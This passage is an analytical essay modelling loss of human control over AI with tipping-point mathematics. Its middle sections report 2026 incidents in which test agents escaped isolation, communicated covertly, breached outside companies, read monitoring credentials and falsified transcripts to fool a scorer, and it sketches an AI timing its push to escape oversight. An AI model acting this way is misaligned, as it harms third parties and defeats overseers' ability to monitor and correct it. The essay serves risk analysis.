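To leave the valley, the ball must climb from the floor to the ridge, and the height of that climb is the *potential barrier*. On the curve V(g) = mg − g³/3, the floor is at a height of −(2/3)m^1.5 and the ridge at +(2/3)m^1.5, so the barrier is (4/3)m^1.5.

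The physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how the mean escape time depends on such a barrier, in order to explain the speed of chemical reactions. If the barrier is high compared with the noise, the mean time is 2/σ² multiplied by two integrals. One is the integral of exp(−2V/σ²) across the valley, which measures how much room the ball has at the bottom. The other is the integral of exp(2V/σ²) across the ridge, which measures how hard the ridge is to pass. Close to the floor and close to the ridge, V is nearly a parabola with a curvature of 2√m, upwards at the floor and downwards at the ridge. Each integral is therefore the area under a bell curve, σ√(π/(2√m)), times an exponential of the height there. Multiplying everything together gives

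mean escape time ≈ (π/√m) · exp(8m^1.5/(3σ²))

For m = 1 and σ = 0.6 the exponent is 7.41 and the mean escape time is about 5,200 model years. (An exact calculation gives about 5 per cent more.)

The ball's chance of escaping in the next year doesn't depend on how long it has already stayed, so if the mean escape time is T years, the chance of escape within t years is 1 − exp(−t/T).

| Noise σ | Mean escape time (model years) | Chance of escape per decade |
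|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 54 million | 1 in 5.4 million |
| 0.5 | 135,000 | 1 in 13,500 |
| 0.6 | 5,200 | 1 in 520 |
| 0.7 | 730 | 1 in 73 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 1 in 21 |

Doubling the noise σ from 0.4 to 0.8 divides the escape time by about 270,000, because σ appears inside an exponential. This sensitivity also makes the formula nearly useless for forecasting. Even if someone could measure σ for real institutions and narrow it to between 0.5 and 0.7, which would be very hard, the escape time could still be anywhere from 730 to 135,000 years.

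Even with a mean escape time of 5,200 years, the system is as likely to tip in the first decade as in any later one. If m falls from 1 to 0.8, the mean drops to about 700 years, and growth in the need for oversight also shortens it.

Such estimates are useful when the equation is known. Ashwin and colleagues cite Sutera, who calculated an escape time of about 100,000 years for random transitions between warm and cold climates in the one-variable climate model. This agrees well with the observed average, but it doesn't explain why the transitions come at regular intervals.

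### Many small pushes or one large one

In the Kramers picture, the ball escapes through an unlucky run of small pushes. With σ = 0.6, a typical push over a hundredth of a year is 0.06. Crossing the whole distance of 2 in that time would take a push 33 times as large, which practically never happens. The pushes have to accumulate, each arriving before the slope has undone the last. For oversight, the equivalent would be a regulator losing a court case, two laboratories having accidents and an agency's best people leaving, all before anyone has repaired any of the damage.

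A single large shock can push society out of the controlled state without such a run of bad luck. Starting from the full buffer at −1, a shock of 1.9 leaves a shortfall of 0.9, which institutions can still close, while a shock of 2.1 leaves a shortfall of 1.1, which they cannot. The shock must therefore be larger than the buffer plus the largest shortfall that institutions can close.

Large shocks of this kind are more likely when the distribution of shocks has a heavy tail, meaning that bigger shocks become rarer only slowly, as with the sizes of earthquakes or the death tolls of wars. In Brownian motion, bigger shocks become rarer extremely fast.

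Suppose one shock arrives each year, its size is always at least 0.1, and the chance that it exceeds any larger size is inversely proportional to the square of that size. The chance that it exceeds 2 is (0.1/2)², or 1 in 400. In a typical decade the largest shock would be about 0.4, which institutions would easily withstand. An analyst who fitted Brownian noise to that decade would conclude that escape takes longer than the age of the universe, when the wait is about 400 years.

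A larger buffer also delays escape much less when shocks are heavy-tailed. Raising m from 1 to 4 doubles the distance to the threshold, which multiplies the escape time by more than 10¹⁸ under Brownian noise with σ = 0.6, but only by four under the heavy-tailed shocks.

The Kramers estimate also fails if disturbances are correlated. If 100 organisations suffer independent failures of the same typical size, most of the failures cancel or come at different times, and the total varies only 10 times as much as one organisation's failures. It varies 100 times as much if they all fail together. Even a correlation of 0.1 between each pair makes the total 3.3 times as variable as it would be with independent failures, which is enough to raise σ from 0.18, at which escape practically never occurs, to 0.6.

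Disturbances can also be correlated in time, when one failure makes the next more likely. Brownian noise cannot represent this, because each disturbance is independent of the last.

### From a shock to a lasting loss of control

The argument that a shock could end human control over AI has three premises. First, some event must increase the shortfall in oversight faster than institutions can respond, either by raising the amount of oversight AI requires or by destroying existing oversight. Second, the increase must be large enough to push society past the threshold. Third, beyond the threshold, institutions must lose capacity faster than they can rebuild it, so that the loss outlasts the event. Three possible shocks show where these premises are strong and where they are weak.

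One possible shock is an AI system acting outside its authority. This suddenly raises the need for oversight, because a system that people thought was contained is not, and the system may also attack the means of oversight directly. This has happened on a small scale with agents, programs in which an AI model pursues a task through many steps by itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026, days after attacking another company, OpenAI's agents breached OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The first premise therefore has direct support, but the second has much less, because one company's test environment is very different from a society's capacity to oversee AI.

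A war or a financial crisis could do more damage, even if no AI misbehaved. A government under attack might let AI systems choose targets or allocate supplies without the usual approvals, and a bank in a crash might let them trade without the usual limits. A large jump is more plausible here because people waive these safeguards deliberately and in many institutions at once. The third premise is doubtful, because emergency arrangements do end, if slowly. Britain, for example, ended the last of its wartime food rationing in 1954, nine years after the war. Hasty delegation to AI would become permanent only if the emergency lasted, if rivals kept their own systems running, or if the people who used to do the work had gone.

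The third candidate is a simultaneous failure of widely used models, which is correlated by definition. The models might share a flaw, or competing organisations might all depend on the same few suppliers. A supplier can usually withdraw a faulty model and restore an older one, so in most cases society would recover within days. Recovery fails if the institutions that should manage it depend on the failed models.

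These shocks can also trigger one another. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security writer Schneier (2026) thinks the July breach would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. If he is right, the size of a shock depends as much on politics as on the number of machines affected, and a minor technical event could cause the emergency that leads to hasty delegation.

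### The incidents of 2026

The July breach is the best-documented case. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, one of them an experimental model for internal use only, and had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given tasks that were impossible as set, and they seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

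According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier writes that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents tampered with the company's public models.

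Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. A misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told in their instructions that they had no access. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a malicious software package was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

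Nobody noticed quickly.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet (8 July) to OpenAI linking them to the breach (20 July) | 12 days |
| Start of the compromise of Hugging Face (11 July) to OpenAI's first containment measures (20 July) | 9 days |
| Start of the compromise to shutdown of the last known copy in the experimental model's family (29 July) | 18 days |
| Anthropic's earliest breach (April) to its discovery (24 July) | 12 to 16 weeks |

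Hugging Face did better, detecting the intrusion and publishing an account of it by 16 July. Anthropic found its own incidents within two days of starting to look, but it looked only because OpenAI had disclosed the July breach. The two affected organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the incidents.

According to OpenAI, the breach followed an apparent recovery. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over a shared software service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, changed its defences, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out. OpenAI admits that its incident response leaders hadn't grasped how significant it was that the agents were communicating with one another.

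It is also unclear how much oversight contributed to the eventual recovery. Wijk and colleagues describe the attack winding down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI made the connection eight days later. Hugging Face's defenders were certainly doing their job, but a system can also settle because the shocks stop, and that kind of recovery is little evidence of how strongly oversight restores control.

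Unlike Brownian noise, these disturbances were correlated, both across agents and over time. Hundreds of agents pushed in the same direction because they shared what they learned. An earlier containment failure also contributed to a later one. The experimental model had trained while earlier agents already had an unauthorised message board and a route to the internet, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings.

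The evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of 7 to 13 July, and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The companies themselves supplied the timeline of detection and repair and most of the damage figures.

### Why surviving these incidents proves little

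All four breaches count as incidents in the sense used here, because existing oversight brought the systems back under control. These recoveries are weak evidence that the controlled state is robust. Even if the breaches were independent draws from the same distribution, we could only conclude with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 53 per cent of such shocks lead to a lasting loss of control. The breaches are hardly independent, since three of them came to light in one company's review.

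The incidents show roughly how oversight responds to small deviations near the bottom of the valley, but not how far away the ridge is. In the oversight model, the rate at which small deviations shrink gives the distance to the ridge, because both equal 2√m. That equality comes from the model's parabola. A real institution might handle a hundred small breaches quickly and still collapse under one that disables its monitoring, staff and suppliers together.

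Larger shocks also leave less time to respond. Suppose that an emergency measure can cut the shortfall by 0.5 whenever officials use it. After a shock of 2.1 from the full buffer, they have about 8.6 model months to use it in time. After a shock of 2.4, they have about 33 days. The real delays in the table would fit easily into the longer window, but a delay as long as Anthropic's would miss the shorter one. A response time that is harmless after a small shock may therefore be too long after a large one, though the model's months should not be read as calendar months.

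Hugging Face's experience suggests how recovery might fail. Its staff needed AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because the safety filters could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. The staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. The same problem had made several suppliers' models unusable just when defenders needed them, and in a larger crisis defenders might have no substitute.

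There are also reasons to discount the incidents. They happened in tests with safeguards removed, and OpenAI found that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used with its public product. If that result holds up, AI systems in ordinary use produce far fewer such shocks, though it wouldn't show how large the rare ones could be.

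A shock might even strengthen control. Gardels reports in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the unnamed head of an AI company told the computer scientist Stuart Russell that he expected governments to act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he regarded this as the best case. In the model, such a disaster would be a shock that stops short of the threshold and prompts a rise in m. This possibility is the strongest reason to doubt the third premise, because the shock would lead to rebuilding rather than erosion. OpenAI responded this way on a small scale when it stopped all training of the experimental model on 25 July. But relying on a disaster is a terrible plan, because nobody can choose its size and the executive's alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

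### An AI that chooses its moment

One objection to treating AI misbehaviour as noise is that the mathematics of noise applies to random shocks, and the misbehaviour may not be random. A goal-directed AI system that wanted to escape oversight might hold back while oversight was strong, then push when it was weak and keep pushing in the same direction.

The objection is right for an AI system of that kind, and the error isn't small. Adding a steady push p to the model gives dg/dt = g² − m + p. With m = 1, a push below 1 leaves a stable valley, and one above 1 removes it for as long as the push lasts. A push of 1.1 a year carries the ball from the valley floor to the old ridge in about eight years. That push is less than twice the size of a typical year's random disturbance at σ = 0.6, yet the mean escape time from those disturbances alone is 5,200 years. The AI system can also wait until ordinary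 disturbances have raised the shortfall to −0.4, two standard deviations above its usual level, when a single jump of 1.4 is enough instead of 2.

Noise can still be a good description of deliberate pushes if their timing and direction don't depend on the state of oversight. An insurer can treat burglaries as random even though each burglar chooses a house with care, because there are many burglars and their plans have nothing to do with the insurer's finances. In the 2026 incidents, the timing apparently didn't depend on the state of oversight. OpenAI's agents acted when OpenAI happened to run its tests, and their aim was a passing score. Anthropic saw "no evidence" that its models were pursuing goals of their own, and one of the three stopped when it realised that its target was real. This is Anthropic's judgement of its own models, made before an independent review.

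The agents did respond to defences, however. Unlike random shocks, they found a second route after OpenAI closed the first, and they worked on hiding their tracks. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately rely on. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and there was little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers, so they fall somewhere between random noise and a deliberate opponent.

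The valley, the ridge and the distance between them still apply when an opponent chooses the pushes. The opponent still has to move the shortfall past the threshold, and a larger m still makes that harder. But the mean escape time and the probability per decade no longer apply, because both assume that the pushes are independent of the state of the system. The useful quantity against an opponent is the smallest push that would succeed at the worst moment. It also depends on what the opponent can do, so frequencies from past incidents are a poor guide to it. An AI system that was waiting for the right moment to act would cause no incidents in the meantime, and anyone who estimated σ from those quiet years would conclude that the controlled state was safe for millions of years.

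## Rate-induced tipping: how a system fails to follow a moving equilibrium

In rate-induced tipping, the valley stays as deep as before but moves sideways faster than the ball can follow. For AI oversight, this would mean that every stage of AI's development has a sustainable level of testing, monitoring and legal authority. Institutions would reach that level if AI stopped advancing for a while, but AI reaches the next stage before they get there.

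### The lag behind a moving equilibrium

Suppose that a system closes its distance from equilibrium at a speed proportional to that distance, as Ashwin and colleagues assume in the simplest version of the theory:

dx/dt = −(x − x*)/τ

Here x* is the moving equilibrium and τ is the recovery time, in which a small disturbance shrinks to about 37 per cent of its original size. If x* moves at a steady speed v, the system falls behind until it is moving as fast as x*. The distance at which that happens is the *lag*:

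lag = v × τ

The system tips if the lag exceeds D, the distance from the equilibrium to the threshold, so the critical speed is D/τ, where τ is the recovery time. If the recovery time is 2 years and the distance is 3 units, the critical speed is 1.5 units a year. When the equilibrium moves at 1 unit a year, the lag approaches 2 units and the system never tips. At 2 units a year, the lag would approach 4 units, but the system tips when it exceeds 3, after about 2.8 years.

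Because the lag takes time to build, a system can avoid tipping even if its equilibrium briefly moves faster than the critical speed, D/τ. If the equilibrium moved at 2 units a year for two years and then stopped, the lag would peak at about 2.5 units and then shrink back toward zero. A system is therefore safe if its equilibrium never exceeds the critical speed, but may or may not tip if it sometimes does.

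The speed v of the equilibrium equals the speed of the forcing multiplied by how far the equilibrium shifts per unit of forcing. A slow forcing can therefore be dangerous if the equilibrium is very sensitive to it. For example, if an AI that can work unsupervised for a week required twice as much oversight as one that can work for a day, progress that looked modest on a capability test could still move the equilibrium quickly.

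The rule is also too optimistic for most systems, because it holds only if the pull towards equilibrium keeps growing all the way to the threshold. In the ball's landscape, the slope is steepest partway up and flattens out towards the ridge. Once the ball lags beyond the steepest point, the pull on it weakens as the lag grows, so it moves more slowly and falls behind faster.

### When the old equilibrium lies beyond the new threshold

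*Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems* (Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether a system can tip in this way, which compares the landscape before and after a change in conditions. The system has *threshold instability* if the new ridge lies between the old valley floor and the new one. The paper calls this condition *basin instability* when the ridge separates the basins of two stable states.

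Suppose the valley floor is at 0 and the ridge is at −3, and a change in conditions shifts both to the right by 4. The floor is now at 4 and the ridge at 1, so the old floor is to the left of the ridge. If the change is slow enough, the ball stays in the valley and ends up near 4. If the change is instantaneous, the ball is still at 0 when the ridge arrives at 1, and it rolls away to the left. Between these extremes there must be a *critical rate* at which the ball stops following the valley and tips. A shift of 2 would leave the ridge at −1, and the ball would stay in the valley however fast the shift happened.

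Rate-induced tipping involves no critical level, because a stable state exists before, during and after the change. Someone who held conditions fixed at each stage and checked for a stable state would always find one, and might conclude that the whole change was safe.

Threshold instability guarantees that some version of the change will tip the system, but not that every fast version will. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) explains that a system with one variable can undergo rate-induced tipping only if it has basin instability, whereas a system with several variables can sometimes tip without it. The oversight of AI presumably involves many variables, such as staff, law and technical knowledge, so the absence of basin instability wouldn't prove that it was safe.

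To measure a critical rate, Ritchie and colleagues fix the size of the change and the shape of its path over time, and vary only how fast it runs. The critical rate therefore depends on the particular change as well as on the system. A larger shift carries the ridge further past the ball's starting point, so even a slower change can leave the ball behind. A change that happens mostly in one burst also builds up more lag than an even change of the same size and duration. Anyone who claims that AI is progressing too fast for society to follow therefore needs to specify how large a change they mean and how it is spread over time.

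### Herbivores, an ocean current and a power grid

Ritchie and colleagues tested these ideas on three models. In each, they raised the forcing smoothly to a level below the critical one and held it there, repeating the run at different speeds. The rates below set how fast the forcing rises, and they cannot be compared across rows because the models run on different timescales.

| System | Rate at which it follows | Critical rate | Rate at which it tips |
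|---|---|---|---|
| Plants and herbivores | 0.03 | about 0.0453 | 0.1 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 0.005 | about 0.01645 | 0.017 |
| Power grid | slower rises | not given | 50, 130 and 400 |

The first model is a predator–prey system of herbivores and plants. A change in the environment raises the plants' growth rate from 0.5 to 0.6 a day and the herbivores' death rate from 0.125 to about 0.128 a day, which is about halfway to the critical level. The herbivores increase slightly in the slow run, but in the fast run they die out and the plants take over. By the curve's formula, the middle four-fifths of the change takes about 84 days in the slow run, 56 days at the critical rate and 25 days in the fast run.

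O'Keeffe and Wieczorek explain how a vicious cycle can starve herbivores when their food grows faster. Rabbits eat more as plants grow, but only up to a point, since they can't graze on plants that are too tall and they avoid overgrown bushes where predators may hide. If the plants' growth rate rises slowly, the rabbits multiply and keep the plants short. If it rises quickly, the plants outgrow the height at which rabbits feed best, the rabbits eat and breed less, and the plants grow taller still. Overloaded institutions in the oversight model erode in a similar way.

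O'Keeffe and Wieczorek also mapped how the critical rate depends on the size of the change. They held the death rate fixed and raised the plant growth rate from 0.75 per day. Increases of less than about 0.33 didn't tip the system at any speed. For much larger increases, the critical rate hardly depended on the size, and the herbivores died out if the growth rate's maximum speed of increase was above about 0.045 per day per day.

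The second model simulates the Atlantic overturning circulation, in which warm, salty water flows north, cools, sinks and returns along the ocean floor. Fresh water, such as meltwater from Greenland, makes the surface water less dense and so less likely to sink. The model divides the ocean into a few large boxes and tracks the salt in two of them. Ritchie and colleagues raised the flow of fresh water from zero to 365,000 cubic metres a second. The circulation weakened a little and then held when they raised the flow slowly, but it collapsed when they raised it only about 3 per cent faster than the critical rate.

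In the power grid simulations, doubling the variable part of demand caused a blackout at all three of the plotted rates, though slower rises did no harm. When demand instead fell back as quickly as it had risen, the grid still blacked out at a rate of 50. At 130 the voltage dropped and slowly recovered, and at 400 nothing noticeable happened, because the spike was over before the grid could respond. A faster change is therefore not always more dangerous if it is temporary. O'Keeffe and Wieczorek likewise found two critical rates for a temporary rise in plant growth, with the herbivores dying out only at speeds between them. A new AI capability rarely goes away, so a lasting rise is the more relevant case for AI.

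All these results come from simple models with idealised changes, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge. The ocean case has the best independent support, because they cite two studies in which the circulation also collapsed under fast changes in more complete climate models. For the power grid, they cite a real event, a near-blackout in England after a football semi-final in 1990. Operators had expected high demand at the end of the match, but not extra time and penalties, and when the match ended, demand rose too fast for them to react. This is a good example of speed mattering more than size, but nothing tipped, and the surge was also a shock because of its unexpected timing.

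The paper ends by calling control of the rate "equally as important" as control of the final level, but the University of Exeter's press release about it, *Tipping points can be triggered unexpectedly by dangerous rates of change*, describes the rate as often more important. The three cases can't show which matters more, because Ritchie and colleagues chose changes that stop short of the critical level, so only the rate could cause tipping.

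### A system with only one stable state

In the three cases above, the system had another stable state to fall into, but the *compost bomb* shows that rate-induced failure doesn't require one. *Excitability in ramped systems* (Wieczorek, Ashwin and colleagues, 2010) analyses a model of peat, a soil rich in carbon from dead plants. Microbes digest the carbon and give off heat, and they work faster when warm. The model tracks the soil's temperature and carbon content while the air above warms at a constant rate.

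For any fixed air temperature, peat soil has exactly one stable state. But if the air warms faster than about 0.08 °C a year, the soil temperature rises sharply and the peat releases its carbon explosively.

The instability arises because the stock of carbon lags behind the warming. Warm soil can hold much less carbon in equilibrium than cold soil. In the model, the equilibrium stock falls from about 50 to about 20 kilograms per square metre as the air warms from 0 to 10 °C. Microbes consume the surplus gradually if the warming is slow, but if it is fast, the soil becomes warm while it still holds as much carbon as a cold soil, and the microbes produce heat faster than it can escape. The heat also has to be trapped. In the University of Exeter's *The 'compost bomb' could be linked to peatland forest fires*, Catherine Luke, who first described the instability with Peter Cox, considers it most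 likely in drying organic soils under an insulating layer of lichen or moss.

When the fuel runs out, the soil cools and carbon starts to build up again. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, made the model more realistic by having the microbes die off when the soil gets too hot, and ran it with weather based on records from Cherskii in Siberia. In the simulation, a summer heatwave in the tenth year sent the soil into a hot state that lasted more than a decade and released most of its carbon. The soil then stayed cooler than before for over a century while its carbon slowly recovered. O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that this is a main cause of "zombie fires", which smoulder under peat through the winter and reappear in spring. Their hypothesis rests on a simple model, and the usual explanation is that surface wildfires start these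 fires.

The compost bomb weakens the objection that loss of control over AI is a matter of degree with no sharp threshold. The peat model has no second stable state and no boundary between states, so O'Sullivan and colleagues find a range of critical rates instead of a single value. The soil still fails if conditions change too fast. This failure does require a feedback that runs away for a time, so a reader who doubts that overload erodes oversight can also doubt this version of the argument.

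Rate-induced failure need not be permanent. O'Sullivan and colleagues call this kind of tipping reversible, although recovery takes longer than a human lifetime. If nobody could reliably correct AI systems for a decade, and oversight then recovered without extraordinary effort, the failure would fall between an incident and a lasting loss. But it is hard to say what would bring oversight back. Peat recovers because the fire uses up its fuel. For AI, the nearest equivalent to that fuel might be the tasks that people have yet to hand over, since the need for oversight might stop growing once AI systems did nearly everything they could. However, the tasks already handed over would still need oversight, whereas burnt carbon no longer feeds the fire.

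### When the need for oversight outgrows institutions

In the oversight model, the forcing q is the amount of oversight that AI requires, and it grows at a rate r. If q stopped growing at any level, actual oversight, s, would settle at q + √m. With m = 1, this equilibrium is always one unit above q and rises at the same rate.

At r = 0.5, the shortfall follows dg/dt = g² − 0.5, which is zero at g = −0.71. The buffer shrinks from 1 to 0.71 and stays there, so institutions lag 0.29 behind their equilibrium. This is close to the linear rule's 0.25, which uses a recovery time of half a year because small deviations shrink at a rate of 2.

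The linear rule does much worse on the critical rate. The distance from the valley to the ridge is 2, so the rule gives 2/0.5 = 4. The true value is 1. Institutions can add at most m = 1 a year, so if need grows faster than that, they fall behind wherever they start. At r = 1.2 no steady buffer exists, and the shortfall runs away to infinity about 6.1 model years after leaving the resting buffer of 1. At r = 2 it takes about 2.4 years. (The disappearance of the steady buffer at r = 1 is a fold in the equation for g, but the equilibrium at any fixed level of need survives.)

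Institutions fall behind whenever need grows faster than they can build, but in this model the delay becomes a loss of control only because overload is assumed to erode their ability to build. Suppose instead that they kept building at full speed however large the shortfall. At r = 1.2 the buffer would still run out after 2.6 years, and a shortfall would then grow by 0.2 a year. It would be only about 0.7 by the time the original model runs away. If AI then stopped advancing, institutions would close the gap in about eight months.

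The critical rate of 1 applies when need grows indefinitely and the buffer starts at its resting level. If the growth eventually stops, institutions can withstand a faster rate, provided the total rise is small enough.

| Growth in need r | Smallest total rise that tips the system | Duration of that rise (model years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | none | – |
| 1.2 | 6.2 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
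| 10 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| instantaneous | 2 | 0 |

A rise in need of less than 2 does not tip the system at any speed, as the test for threshold instability predicts. Oversight starts one unit above the old need, and the new threshold is one unit below the new need, so the old level of oversight is below the new threshold only if need has risen by more than 2. If need keeps growing, the total rise will eventually exceed 2, and whether the system tips will then depend only on the rate.

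Whether a system tips depends on the timing of a change as well as its total size. Suppose need rises by 3 over three years. If it rises evenly, by 1 a year, a buffer of 0.25 remains at the end. If the whole rise comes in the first year, the shortfall reaches 1.45 by the end of that year, which is past the threshold, and grows out of control during the second year even though need has stopped rising. An analyst who had only the three-year average could not tell the two cases apart. This seems important for AI, where a single new model can bring a large part of several years' progress.

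The critical rate also depends on where the system starts. Ashwin and colleagues derive a critical rate of m − g² for a system that starts with a shortfall g between 0 and √m. With m = 1, this rate is 0.75 for a shortfall of 0.5 and only 0.19 for a shortfall of 0.9. These are also the speeds at which institutions under that much strain can build. A rate of progress that a society could follow for decades from a full buffer might therefore be too fast for the same society after a crisis.

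### The slow passage

The run at r = 1.2 spends most of its 6.1 years looking fairly harmless.

| Model year | Shortfall g | Growth of shortfall per year | Oversight added per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.38 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 2 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.28 |

The buffer shrinks quickly at first, because institutions with a large buffer see no reason to build. As the buffer shrinks, they build faster, and the shortfall grows more slowly. It takes about 3.8 years to rise from −0.5 to 0.5, because need grows by 1.2 a year and institutions add nearly 1. Strain then begins to slow institutions down. The shortfall passes 1 after about 5.1 years and grows out of control less than a year later.

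From the first day, the system is on course to tip if the need for oversight keeps growing at this rate. Yet the total amount of oversight rises in each of the first five years, and around year 3 institutions are adding it almost as fast as they ever can. An official who judged them by new inspectors hired, tests run or laws passed would have good reason to be pleased. The failure shows up in the gap between need and supply, and need is harder to measure than supply.

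The early years are also hard to distinguish from those of a society that never tips, such as one with r = 0.9, where the buffer settles at 0.32. After one year the buffer is 0.56 in that society and 0.38 in the one that will fail. Both have lost much of their buffers, and in both the loss is slowing. Anyone whose estimate of the need for oversight could be off by 0.2 could easily confuse the two.

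The closer the growth rate r is to the critical rate m, the longer the passage takes. Its length is roughly π/√(r − m), so cutting r − m to a quarter doubles the time. At r = 1.01, the shortfall takes about 30 years to run away and spends 27 of them between −0.5 and 0.5, where institutions would seem to be just about coping.

The same kind of delay seen in the oversight model also occurs in O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's ecosystem model. When conditions change at exactly the critical rate, the plants and herbivores follow the moving unstable equilibrium indefinitely, like a ball balanced on a moving ridge. At rates slightly above or below the critical one, the system stays near the unstable equilibrium for a long time before it either tips or returns to the stable equilibrium.

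## Whether AI capability is outrunning the institutions that oversee it

AI could advance very fast without causing rate-induced tipping. Tipping would require that more capable AI needs more oversight and that institutions can expand oversight only so fast. The need for oversight would have to exceed that rate of expansion for long enough to leave institutions far behind. Being far behind would also have to make it harder for them to catch up, because otherwise they would only be late.

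Researchers have measured how fast AI capability advances much more carefully than how fast institutions adapt, and nobody has measured the two in the same units. The first two claims are plausible and have some support. The third depends on a choice of scale that the evidence doesn't settle, and the fourth is close to a guess.

### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI capability is METR's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) timed experts on software and research tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. METR published a revised set of tasks in January 2026 that gave a doubling time of 89 days since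 2024, though a correction that March lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to a fifth.

All of the original tasks involved software or research, which METR calls an important limitation in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) because AI abilities vary greatly between kinds of task. The measurements have also become less precise as models have improved. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts predicting in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, METR had estimated 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and she thought her forecast much too conservative. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of this range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at four months per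 doubling.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements based on much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

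The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By its September 2026 figures, the best score has risen roughly linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times in five. Fourteen points a year is then 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, so linear growth on Epoch's index corresponds to exponential growth in METR's horizon.

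### Steady drift or acceleration

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from a one-hour time horizon to a two-hour one is as large a step as going from ten hours to twenty. A test can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. METR's method treats every doubling as an equal step because it fits a model's success rate against the logarithm of task length, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*. This is a sensible way to fit a curve, but it doesn't show that every doubling adds equally to the work of oversight.

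For rate-induced tipping, the thing to know is how the need for oversight, q, depends on capability. Let C be the time horizon and T the number of years it takes to double. If every doubling adds the same amount of need, k, then

q = k·log₂C, so r = k/T

and need grows at a constant rate r, as in the oversight model. If need is instead proportional to capability, so that an AI with twice the horizon needs twice the oversight, then r itself doubles every T years. It will eventually pass any fixed critical rate.

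The table shows both cases, with the most oversight that institutions can add set to m = 1 unit a year.

| Doubling time of capability | Doublings a year | Equal steps: most need per doubling that institutions can follow indefinitely | Proportional need: time for r to rise tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.7 | 0.58 | 23 months |
| 4 months | 3 | 0.33 | 13 months |
| 89 days | 4.1 | 0.24 | 10 months |

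If each doubling adds the same amount of need, k, then whether society can keep up depends on the size of k. With k = 0.4 and a doubling time of seven months, r is 0.69 and society keeps a buffer of 0.56 for as long as the growth lasts. If the doubling time then falls to four months, r rises to 1.2, which is above the critical rate, and the shortfall grows without bound within about five and a half model years. With k = 0.2, society could keep up at all three rates in the table. Measurements of AI alone cannot distinguish these cases.

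If need is proportional to capability, k and m hardly matter in the long run. If need is growing at a tenth of the critical rate today and capability doubles every four months, need will be growing at the critical rate in about 13 months. Making institutions ten times faster would delay this by only another 13 months. Weaker relationships between need and capability also only delay the problem. If need grew with the square root of capability, it would double every eight months, and r would still pass any fixed limit.

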